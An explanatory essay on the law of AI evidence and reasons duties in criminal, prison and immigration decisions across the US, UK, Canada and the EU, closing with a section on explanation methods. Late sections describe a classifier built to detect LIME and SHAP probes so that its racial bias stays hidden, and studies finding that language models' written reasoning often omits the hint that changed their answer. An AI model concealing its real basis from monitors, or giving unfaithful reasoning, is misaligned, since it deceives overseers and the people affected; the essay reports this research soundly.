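Suppose prosecutors call a police officer who uploaded a photograph, clicked "search" and printed the name that came back. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts evidence rules, describes such a witness in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) as someone who merely "pressed the button". The officer isn't giving an expert opinion, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, probably doesn't apply either, because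 a program isn't a person.

Prosecutors would have to show that a printout of a facial recognition match is authentic, but they need only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is. A written certificate can replace an officer's testimony on this point. But if a human examiner had compared the same two faces and reached the same conclusion, the judge would have had to assess the examiner's methods before the jury heard the examiner's testimony.

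### What happened to Rule 707

The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap and published it in August 2025. The draft applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

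Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover a fax. Some thought it was too early for a rule. Others feared that a rule setting out how to use AI evidence without an expert would encourage lawyers to do so. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee, rejected that last objection in a February letter, writing that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

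Roth seems right about the text of the rules. A sceptical judge could try to apply Rule 701, which stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that need specialised knowledge. But the officer could reply that the opinion came from the program and they were only reporting it.

The committee then revised the draft to replace "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", require advance notice to the other side, and drop an exemption for simple scientific instruments. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

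Under the draft note to judges, a judge should in most cases find that a method nobody can explain hasn't been shown to be reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) had suggested that a party could overcome this by showing how the developers trained the system and that it has a low error rate. The revised note requires an expert to make that case, but only to persuade the judge to admit the output. Roth assumed that the expert wouldn't always have to testify even for that, since lawyers can already submit an expert's conclusions by affidavit at admissibility hearings. The party could then show the output to the jury without an expert, and the note acknowledges that the inability to cross-examine is a concern.

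When the committee met on 7 May, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department said the department would rather have no Rule 707. Shapiro argued that trial judges can already insist on an expert and that the problem has yet to appear in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, answered that defenders are already seeing such evidence. Owens distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool's conclusions about patterns and relationships in those contents. Roth added that, under the present rules, a judge could admit such conclusions through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

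Both sides could be right about how common the problem is, because a lawyer who doesn't know that a rule might apply has no reason to object. A defence lawyer in a busy court may treat an AI-generated chart of a client's contacts as an ordinary phone record and not challenge it, so there would be no reported ruling for the Justice Department to find.

The committee agreed unanimously to take the revised rule to a conference of technical experts and practising lawyers, planned for its autumn 2026 meeting. It did not seek a second round of public comment. The Standing Committee, which oversees it, received the matter in June for information, not approval. Furman noted that a companion rule on deepfakes could not take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it in summer 2026. On the same timetable, a Rule 707 published in summer 2027 would take effect in December 2029 at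 the earliest. Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026) already includes a state Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which took effect on 6 March 2026 after a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature.

### A program cannot take the witness stand

The US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, which usually means cross-examining them in front of the jury. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this right to a case in which an expert presented the drug test findings of an analyst who did not testify. The Court held that an expert may not pass on an absent analyst's statements in this way if the analyst made them for use as evidence. Furman's committee found that most lower courts read the decision as also forbidding the expert to rely on the absent analyst's report.

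If a program does the analyst's work, this protection may disappear. *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) concerned a man charged with re-entering the country illegally, who said he was still in Mexico when border agents arrested him. Prosecutors produced a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates an agent had recorded. A federal appeals court reasoned that the program had placed the marker, so no person had made a statement for the defence to cross-examine. This reasoning is fairly harmless for a marker on a map, which anyone can check, but more troubling for an inference that only one company's software can produce. A laboratory could replace its analyst with a model and leave the defendant with nobody to question about the analysis.

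Cross-examination can reveal that a human witness had a poor view, has forgotten something or is lying. Software goes wrong in other ways, such as a coding error, unrepresentative training data or use on material it can't handle, and questioning the officer who ran it would reveal few of these failures. Roth argued in a 2017 article, *Machine Testimony*, that courts need safeguards designed for them.

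Independent testing can show how often the tool is wrong. Under the draft note to Rule 707, judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the tool, whether its training data represent the relevant population, and whether testers validated it in conditions similar to the case. The last point matters a great deal for face searches, because good results on sharp photographs are weak evidence of how the tool will perform on a blurred still from a shop camera.

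Letting the defence run the tool is the closest substitute for cross-examining a witness. With face recognition, the defence could crop or brighten the photograph and see whether the client is still the top match. It could also search for someone known not to be in the database and see how high the best lookalike scores. If a language model wrote a summary, the defence could have the model write it ten times and see how often the damaging sentence appears. The defence would need the same version and settings that produced the evidence, or the vendor could dismiss the results.

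Different programs can also disagree. In Nick Hillary's murder case in New York in 2016, the competing DNA programs TrueAllele and STRmix reached different conclusions about the same sample. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not validated the program itself. The draft note would let lawyers use a system's inconsistent outputs much as they use a witness's inconsistent statements.

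An expert can explain what data the tool was trained on, when it tends to fail and whether the operator followed the instructions. The expert can also admit under oath what nobody knows, which may include why the model produced this output. But an expert with no test results and no access to the system can offer little beyond confidence in the tool. If a court can't insist on all three safeguards, it should at least seek tests on similar material and a chance for the defence to run the tool. The expert is then useful mainly for explaining the results to the jury.

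The draft note also suggests telling jurors that AI output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable. This is easy and probably worth doing, but like the COMPAS warnings in Wisconsin, it doesn't include how often the tool is wrong.

### Decisions outside the trial

Even a strict Rule 707 would not apply to most decisions about liberty. The federal evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, do not apply when a judge issues a warrant, considers bail or passes sentence, and many states have similar exemptions. A prosecutor could therefore use a face match to get an arrest warrant and then fail to get the same match admitted at trial. In England and Wales, the Parole Board and the immigration tribunals can consider material that a criminal court would exclude. A prisoner who contests a risk score there will usually have to challenge the weight the decision-maker gave it,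 which is difficult unless the decision-maker has explained how they used the score.

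## What reasons must a public authority give?

Judges may require a public body in England and Wales to give reasons, even where no statute does, if they think fairness demands it. Oxford University Press' *Reasons*, a set of textbook notes, gives the example of *Doody* (1993), in which prisoners serving life sentences challenged the minimum terms set by the Home Secretary. The House of Lords quashed the terms, holding that the Home Secretary should have let the prisoners make their case first and had to explain any departure from the term the judges had recommended.

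Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which UK law incorporates, the authorities must also promptly tell anyone they arrest the reasons for the arrest, in language the person understands. This duty also applies to immigration detention, but a sentence or two may be enough to meet it.

### How good the reasons must be

The usual English test comes from *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), a House of Lords case about a 62-year-old Romany woman. She had lived for years without permission in a mobile home on her own land in the Green Belt, where planning rules restrict building. A planning inspector let her stay because of her status as a Gypsy, her serious ill-health and the lack of any other site. The Court of Appeal wanted "a much fuller analysis", but the Lords restored the inspector's decision. Lord Brown wrote that there was "no mystery as to what moved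 the inspector".

Courts have since applied Brown's summary of the law well beyond planning. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the decision-maker reached the decision and what the decision-maker concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", including how any dispute of law or fact was resolved. They can be brief and needn't mention every consideration, but they must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error, such as misunderstanding a policy. A challenge succeeds only if the inadequate reasons have caused the claimant substantial prejudice.

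Suppose a prisoner's violence score counts a fight that the prisoner says involved somebody else. Under *Porter*, if the prison relies on the score and the fight is one of the main issues, it should say in its reasons which account it believed. But it has to discuss the accuracy of the tool that produced the score only if that was also a main issue, and the prisoner can't make it one without knowing that a tool was used.

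A lawyer could use Brown's reasoning to argue against this result. The Lords tolerated short reasons because the readers of a planning decision are "well aware of the issues involved and the arguments advanced". That was true of a council that had just taken part in a planning inquiry, but not of a detainee who has never heard of the score.

The Lords also repeated an earlier ruling that the standard doesn't rise with the importance of the decision, so under *Porter* a prisoner isn't automatically entitled to better reasons than a property developer. In *Vavilov* (2019), however, the Supreme Court of Canada held that when a decision severely affects someone, the reasons must reflect what is at stake. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because English courts expect more detail where the issues call for it.

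### The missing scoring matrix

Public authorities give reasons after a decision, when it may be too late to correct a score. Canadian law normally requires the federal prison service to give a prisoner the information it will consider, or a summary of it, before making a decision such as a transfer. *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005) is the leading case on how this requirement applies to a computerised score.

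Terry May and four other men were serving life sentences for murder or manslaughter in a minimum-security prison in British Columbia. The prison service ordered a review of prisoners there who were serving life and had not completed a programme for violent offenders. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Appeal Heard* (2005), a summary issued at the hearing, officials told four of the men that a computerised scale had rated them medium security. They told May that the scale could not rate him as minimum because he had not completed the programme. Officials returned all five to medium security, though none had been accused of new misconduct.

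The men asked for the scoring matrix, which set out how the scale turned facts about a prisoner into points. Officials replied that no matrix was available. The first judge to hear the case accepted this in a 2001 ruling, reproduced on the website Judicial Madness. He reasoned that the prison service could not have failed to disclose something that wasn't available, and found that officers had considered each man's case individually.

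The Supreme Court reached the opposite result by six votes to three. It admitted new evidence and found that the matrix had been available all along. According to the law firm Harper Grey, the court held that withholding the matrix breached procedural fairness and the prison service's statutory duty of disclosure, so the transfers were void.

The majority thought the prisoners could not respond meaningfully to their scores because they knew which factors the scale used, but not how it assigned values to those factors or how the values produced the final rating. A prisoner, it reasoned, may want to rebut the evidence behind a particular part of the calculation. So a prisoner in this position needs at least the factors, the points for each and the method of adding them up. To use this information, they also need their own entries. The Public Safety Assessment, with its published points and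 itemised Utah printout, would largely meet this standard, while Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner, received far less information.

Canadian prosecutors must disclose all relevant information to the defence, but the court held that this rule doesn't extend to administrative decisions like these about prisoners. In such decisions, the authority generally has to disclose what it relied on, so that the person knows the case against them. That would cover a scoring matrix but not necessarily source code or the vendor's unpublished tests.

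An official can also depart from the scale. According to testimony on openparliament.ca, a parole officer combines the score with an assessment of escape risk, public safety and the prisoner's adjustment to prison, so the final level sometimes differs from the score. The matrix still matters, even if the prison service might argue that this discretion makes it less important, because a prisoner who can't see how the score was calculated can't tell whether the officer corrected or repeated its mistakes.

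Correctional Service of Canada's *Policy bulletin 451* describes a case after this ruling in which the service again failed to provide the matrix or any details about a confidential source. In that case, *Mission Institution v. Khela* (2014), the Supreme Court found the transfer unlawful and confirmed that provincial courts can also examine whether such decisions are reasonable. Hill (2025) explains in *Supreme Court decision fundamentally changes how courts treat internal prison decisions* that prisoners can now also use habeas corpus, an application to have a court test whether a detention is lawful, when officials refuse to move them to lower security. They can therefore use it to challenge a bad score that keeps them where they are, as well as one that gets them moved.

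Disclosing a tool's scoring matrix does not show that the tool works. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken its duty to use accurate information, because it kept using risk tools despite long-standing doubts about whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, needed research on the tools to make that argument, since his own scores would not have been enough.

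England has no exact equivalent of *May*, but *Lumba* (2011) comes close. The Home Office had a published policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences, and a secret one under which it detained nearly all of them. The UK Supreme Court held the detentions unlawful and said that the government must publish whatever people need to know about a policy to make informed representations before a decision. A migrant could argue that this includes the rules of a scoring tool. Winning such a case may bring little money, though. The claimants received only nominal damages, because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them under its published policy.

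### What the Court of Justice requires of a score

In the European Union, the most detailed rulings on explaining scores come from credit disputes. They rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

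The first difficulty is that the organisation making the decision often didn't calculate the score it used. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German bank had refused someone a loan after a credit agency supplied a poor score. The agency told the applicant the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the weights as a trade secret and said that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be unable to get an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score had been produced and the agency wouldn't have to explain it.

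In the second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because a formula alone is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

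This last suggestion is useful because it shows people which facts are worth disputing. In the earlier bail example, it would direct the defence lawyer to the pending charge, which had moved the client up two groups.

The court also rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. A company that wants to protect information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. This resembles the protective order that the New Jersey court granted in *Pickett*, except that the authority or court may decide, after seeing the material, to withhold it from the individual.

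### Police and prisons have separate rules

Neither credit ruling directly binds a police force investigating a crime, because the GDPR excludes processing by authorities that prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or carry out criminal sentences. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs their processing through each member state's implementing laws. Processing for immigration detention that isn't part of a criminal matter usually falls under the GDPR, subject to national restrictions.

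The directive also forbids solely automated decisions with serious effects, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards that include the right to human intervention. But its right of access doesn't mention the logic involved. Only its preamble refers to an explanation, and a preamble guides interpretation without creating a right. Authorities can also restrict access to avoid obstructing an investigation or to protect public security. A suspect might argue that a police decision that draws strongly on a score is automated in the *SCHUFA* sense, since the two laws use similar words. Even if that argument succeeded, it would not give the suspect a right to an explanation.

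The most important ruling for policing is *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), from June 2022. It rests on the EU's directive on airline passenger records and on the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under the directive, authorities check passengers' booking data against databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive. The court upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly.

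It objected to self-learning systems for two reasons. First, the criteria must be settled in advance, which rules out a system that can change its criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Second, if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may lose their right to an effective remedy, in particular the chance to show that the match was discriminatory.

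A model that developers train once and then freeze would avoid the objection about changing criteria, but the objection about opacity could still apply, since a frozen model may be just as hard to understand. However, the court did not ban machine learning in policing. It said that such technology "may" deprive people of a remedy, and it was interpreting a directive about air travel. A government could reasonably distinguish the prison violence estimator used in England and Wales, whose separate curves staff can read, from a model whose results nobody can explain.

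The court had good reason to insist that people be able to challenge a match. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected the matches for at least five of every six people the automated checks had flagged.

It also divided the explanation into two stages. While the authority is handling the case, the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, but the authority needn't reveal the criteria yet. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is threatened. This is a sensible answer to the worry that people will use published criteria to evade checks, though it helps only those who can afford to sue.

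### Article 86, element by element

The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, which could fill part of the gap in police law. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the text as *Article 86*.

Anyone subject to a decision may ask for an explanation if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Detention easily qualifies. The request goes to the "deployer", the organisation that used the system, so a prisoner would write to the prison service and not to the software company.

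Article 86 applies only if the deployer made the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. Unlike the GDPR's rule, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so an authority can't refuse to explain a decision just because an official signed it. This makes Article 86 much better suited to decisions about liberty, which an official almost always signs.

The system must be high-risk and fall under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, in a category other than critical infrastructure. The list includes many tools for identifying people from biometrics, assessing their risk of reoffending, assessing migrants and helping judges apply the law. But the Act lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it only performs a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. A provider of file summaries may well try to rely on this exception.

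Article 86 entitles the person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. In practice, these explanations could contain little detail. An authority might write only that the caseworker considered the score along with the file. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Courts could follow *Dun & Bradstreet*, which used the same purpose to interpret the GDPR.

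EU law, or national law that complies with it, may restrict the Article 86 right to an explanation, and governments will probably do so for sensitive investigations. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 86 matters only when someone has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. People subject to police or prison decisions often have no such GDPR right.

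### When these rights begin

The EU postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). These are the dates that matter for decisions about liberty:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 86, formally |
| 2 December 2027 | The main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for policing, migration and justice |
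| 2 August 2030 | Duties for high-risk systems that public authorities already used before December 2027 and have not significantly changed |
| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI in the EU's large shared databases, such as those for borders and visas |

The first two dates leave it unclear whether people can use the right in Article 86 yet. The article has applied since August, because the amendment did not postpone Chapter IX. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the part of Chapter III that does not apply until December 2027, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. An authority that receives a request today can argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. A claimant could answer that Annex III already lists the system and that lawmakers chose not to delay Article 86. The authority's argument seems a little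 stronger, because Article 86 requires the system to be both high-risk and listed.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. The Act doesn't apply to operators of a high-risk system introduced before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if it doesn't. As worded, this also delays Article 86. The amending regulation clarifies that the relevant date is when the first unit of a model came into use. A police force could therefore buy a system in 2029 and still have until August 2030, provided the model was first used before December 2027 and its design hasn't changed significantly. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the privacy think tank FPF, gives the last date in the table for the shared databases. Many migrants flagged by those databases may have no usable right under Article 86 until then.

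### Automated decisions in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its courts don't have to follow later EU rulings such as *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*. Parliament has also loosened the rules. Under the old law, an organisation could make a significant decision by automated means alone only if a contract required it, a law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally permitted such decisions if there are safeguards. Modified versions of the old limits still apply, mainly to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

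The Act makes a similar change for the police and prisons, which have their own part of the Data Protection Act 2018. Previously, they could make an automated decision only if a law required or authorised it. They now need such a law, or explicit consent, only if the decision relies on sensitive data. Biometric data used to identify someone counts as sensitive, but a criminal record doesn't. So a police force would need legal authority to act automatically on a face match, but might not need it to act on a score built from past convictions.

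Both regimes require the authority to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The police can withhold all these safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then have a person reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, but the suspect may never hear about the decision or the review.

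These rules apply only when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. An authority judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. This test is better than asking only whether a human took part, but the rules still don't cover decisions by a caseworker who reads the file, gives it some thought and mostly follows the score. For most decisions about liberty in England and Wales, the common law on fairness and reasons will therefore matter more than the 2025 Act.

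### Two statements of reasons

An invented case shows what that law asks for in practice. Suppose the Home Office uses a tool that scores the risk that a migrant will abscond. Each missed reporting appointment adds 3 points, having no settled address adds 4, and a total of 12 or more is high. The tool gives Mr A 3 × 3 + 4 = 13. He says that he was in hospital for one of the appointments and that he can live with his sister. A caseworker decides to detain him until his flight, which leaves in 12 days. The caseworker might write:

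> You have been assessed as presenting a high risk of absconding. Having considered all the circumstances of your case, including your representations, I am satisfied that your detention is necessary and proportionate.

Or the caseworker might write:

> I have decided to detain you until your flight on 24 June. A computer tool gave you 13 points for risk of absconding: 9 for missing appointments on 4 March, 1 April and 6 May, and 4 for having no settled address. A score of 12 or more is high. Your hospital letter shows that you could not attend on 1 April, so I have treated your score as 10, which is medium. You offered your sister's address, but she told me this morning that you cannot stay there. My main reason for detaining you is that you left your last address two days after we told you about the flight and did not say where you were going. I considered weekly reporting instead, but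 you have not explained the other two missed appointments and I do not think you would attend. You can apply for bail. I attach the tool's printout and its list of points.

The first statement is inadequate even if the decision is right, because it would fit almost any detainee and conceals that a tool produced the assessment. Mr A raised two disputed facts, and he can't tell what the caseworker concluded about either. Under *Porter* he would still have to show substantial prejudice, but he has a good argument because he doesn't know whether to take the hospital letter to the bail hearing or spend his time finding another address.

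The second statement resolves both disputes. It gives the information that the prisoners in *May* lacked, and it follows the suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet* by showing how the score changes without the disputed appointment. It also gives a reason for detention that doesn't depend on the score. The flight date matters because English law allows this kind of detention only while the Home Office can remove the person within a reasonable time. Mr A can also now challenge the reasons. If his sister never said that he couldn't stay, she can tell the bail judge.

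This probably takes ten minutes longer than the first version, and an official with a long list of cases may object that this is too long. The caseworker would spend most of that time checking the letter and ringing the sister, which they ought to do before detaining anyone.

A good statement of reasons can still be untrue, because the caseworker might have decided on seeing the score of 13 and found the other reasons afterwards, or had a language model write them. Mr A also cannot learn from the statement whether a missed appointment deserves 3 points, or how many people with his score abscond. The caseworker could itemise the score only because this tool adds up points. With a more complicated model, they would need a separate method to estimate how much each missed appointment had contributed, and Mr A would be relying on that estimate being right.

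## Do explanations of AI systems show why they gave their answer?

For a simple score, anyone can work out exactly how much each fact contributed. Suppose a bail tool adds 0.5 for each prior arrest, 1.0 if the person is under 25 and 0.8 for each missed court hearing, and rates a total of 2.5 or more as high. A 22-year-old man with four arrests and no missed hearings scores

0.5 × 4 + 1.0 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.0

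The sum shows where his points came from, but not what makes him different from other defendants. Suppose defendants in this court average one prior arrest and 0.25 missed hearings, and 30% of them are under 25. Their mean score is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0, so his is 2.0 higher. Multiplying each weight by the gap between him and the average divides up that difference:

| Fact | His value | Average | Contribution |
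|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests | 4 | 1 | 0.5 × (4 − 1) = +1.5 |
| Under 25 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.7 |
| Missed hearings | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.2 |

These contributions are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players, and here the facts take the place of the players. The general formula for fact i is

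φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of facts and the sum covers every set S of facts that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score to expect from someone who shares the man's facts in S and is otherwise an average defendant. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected score on learning fact i as well. The first bracket weights the sets so that every order of learning the facts counts equally.

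With three facts, there are four sets to consider for his arrests:

| Facts already known | Expected score before | After learning of four arrests | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| Age | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1/6 |
| Missed hearings | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1/6 |
| Both | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1/3 |

The tool only adds, so the change is always 1.5 and the weighted average is also 1.5. The same calculation gives +0.7 for age and −0.2 for missed hearings.

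A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result. With three arrests the man would score 2.5, which is still high, but with two he would score 2.0, which is below the high group. He would also score 2.0 if he were 25. Age contributed less than half as much to his score as the arrests did, yet a different age would have been enough to move him out of the high group. The counterfactual about arrests is more useful to his lawyer, because two of the four arrests might be someone else's.

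### When the model does more than add

Most trained models combine facts in more complicated ways. Suppose the tool gives an extra point to anyone who is under 25 and has at least three arrests. The man would lose the whole point if either fact were wrong, but the Shapley method has to split it between them. Say 10% of defendants have three or more arrests, and arrests are unrelated to age. Learning about his arrests first raises the expected bonus from 0.03 to 0.3, and learning about them after his age raises it from 0.1 to 1. The arrests get the average of the two increases:

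(0.27 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.585

The same method assigns 0.385 to age. Both figures are correct, but a lawyer could easily conclude that a mistake about the client's arrests accounted for only 0.585 of this bonus, when it accounted for the whole point.

The contribution of the man's arrests also depends on the comparison group. If he is compared with people already in jail, who average four arrests, his own four contribute 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0 to the original score, although his total hasn't changed.

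A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion possible sets of facts, so software has to estimate the Shapley values. The best-known method for this is SHAP (2017). LIME (2016) makes many small changes to one person's record, measures how the model's output changes and fits a simple formula that roughly matches the model for similar records. Both can work without access to the model's internals, which helps a defence expert when the code is a trade secret. But they rely on the model's outputs for altered records, some of which describe people who are unlikely to exist, such as an 18-year-old with 15 convictions.

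Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this weakness. Using real data on people with COMPAS scores, they built a classifier that rated people by race alone. They added a component that detected the artificial records LIME and SHAP generate, and the system rated those records by an irrelevant feature instead. LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature above race. SHAP was harder to fool, but the attack often worked on it too.

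Researchers have since looked for defences. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one that combines the two methods, but a supplier who knew about it could presumably try to get round it. To rule out this kind of deception, a court would need to let an expert inspect the system itself, as the New Jersey court did in *Pickett*.

Explanations can also conflict when nobody has manipulated them. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists and found that 84% had come across conflicting explanation methods in their day-to-day work. They also found no principled way to decide which method to believe. One method might rank a defendant's arrests as the most important factor, while another ranks age first. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the methods agree more often. That would spare a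 court from choosing between them, but the methods could still be wrong when they agree.

### Explanations from an opponent

A company's engineers usually want an accurate explanation so that they can fix the model, but a prosecutor or a detaining authority may want one that survives a challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations fail because of this difference in motive. Whoever provides the explanation can choose the method, its settings and the comparison group. Since there is no single correct explanation to check against, the provider can pick one that the other side has no way to contest, even without a rigged model like Slack's.

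The argument fits criminal cases well. A court could still limit the problem by requiring the authority to choose the method and comparison group before seeing anyone's result, and by letting the defence run its own analysis. If the conclusion changed with every reasonable choice, the judge would at least know not to rely on it.

Even a true explanation of a readable rule may not help the person concerned. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined language models' explanations of why a set of rules had denied requests. The rules were open to inspection, but an explanation could describe them accurately without telling the person what to change. If the 22-year-old hears only that his score is high because of his four arrests, he may spend months getting one struck from his record, which would lower his score to 2.5 but still leave him classified as high risk.

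### The case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build models people can understand, so that courts don't have to rely on post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise, it is wrong about some people, and a defendant can't tell whether they are one of them.

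Rudin and colleagues built such a model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

According to IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, an article from an Australian association of data analysts, these rules predict future arrests as well as COMPAS does, although COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. COMPAS's maker has said that the risk score itself uses far fewer. If his arrests count as offences, the 22-year-old can see that he is in the third group and that he would need to have only one offence to avoid the prediction. He can also see that a 19-year-old man with a clean record is in the first group. The rules make it obvious that someone has to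 decide whether a court should treat a teenager as a likely offender because he is male, which is a moral and legal question.

Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* that the law should require the government to justify using any AI in a criminal case that lawyers, judges and jurors can't fully understand. Without strong evidence, the presumption would favour a readable model. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, told Duke Law School (2026) that a "black box system offers no notice", which the US Constitution requires, along with a hearing, before the government takes away someone's liberty.

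Garrett and Rudin's *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, and even claims that opaque models do "predictably worse" in settings like criminal justice. The argument is plausible for risk scores. Criminal records are short, full of errors and only loosely related to future behaviour, so a complicated model has little extra to find and may learn noise. A readable model also makes a wrong entry easier to spot.

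The prison service in England and Wales put interpretability ahead of predictive performance in its violence estimator, which suggests that it saw a trade-off between the two. Accepting a small loss of accuracy seems reasonable when the alternative is a score that a prisoner can't contest.

R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* describes Levey and Hagemann's argument that transparency rules can't work for machine learning because every machine-learning model is a black box. Rudin's three rules are a counterexample, since a computer learned them from data.

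Face matching is a better example for the opponents. A photograph is a grid of brightness values, none of which means anything alone. Earlier systems measured things like the distance between the eyes, which a witness could explain, but developers abandoned them because neural networks were much more accurate. Readable image models are possible, since Rudin's group has built classifiers that identify a bird by pointing to parts that resemble those of known birds, but searching 10 million faces accurately is much harder.

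Accuracy also protects innocent people. In the earlier example, a search of 10 million faces produced about 100 wrong candidates. A readable matcher with ten times the error rate would produce about 1,000. A government could use this difference to rebut Garrett and Rudin's presumption, at least when police use the match only as a lead. The defence would have to rely on error rates and independent evidence, because an explanation of the match would be of little use. No similar evidence justifies using an opaque bail or parole score.

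### Planting a hint

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like an improvement on LIME and SHAP because the reasons come from the model itself and precede its answer. Researchers test whether those reasons are complete by adding something to the input that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasons mention it.

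The experiment has four steps. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say C. They ask it again with a hint, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the answer changes to A, they conclude that the hint probably caused the change. They then check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. The result is a rate:

changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that changed to match the hint

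A 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that someone reading the model's reasoning could have learned what had changed its answer in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The answer changed to match the hint 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases, or about 70%. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models weren't reliably better. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

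| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
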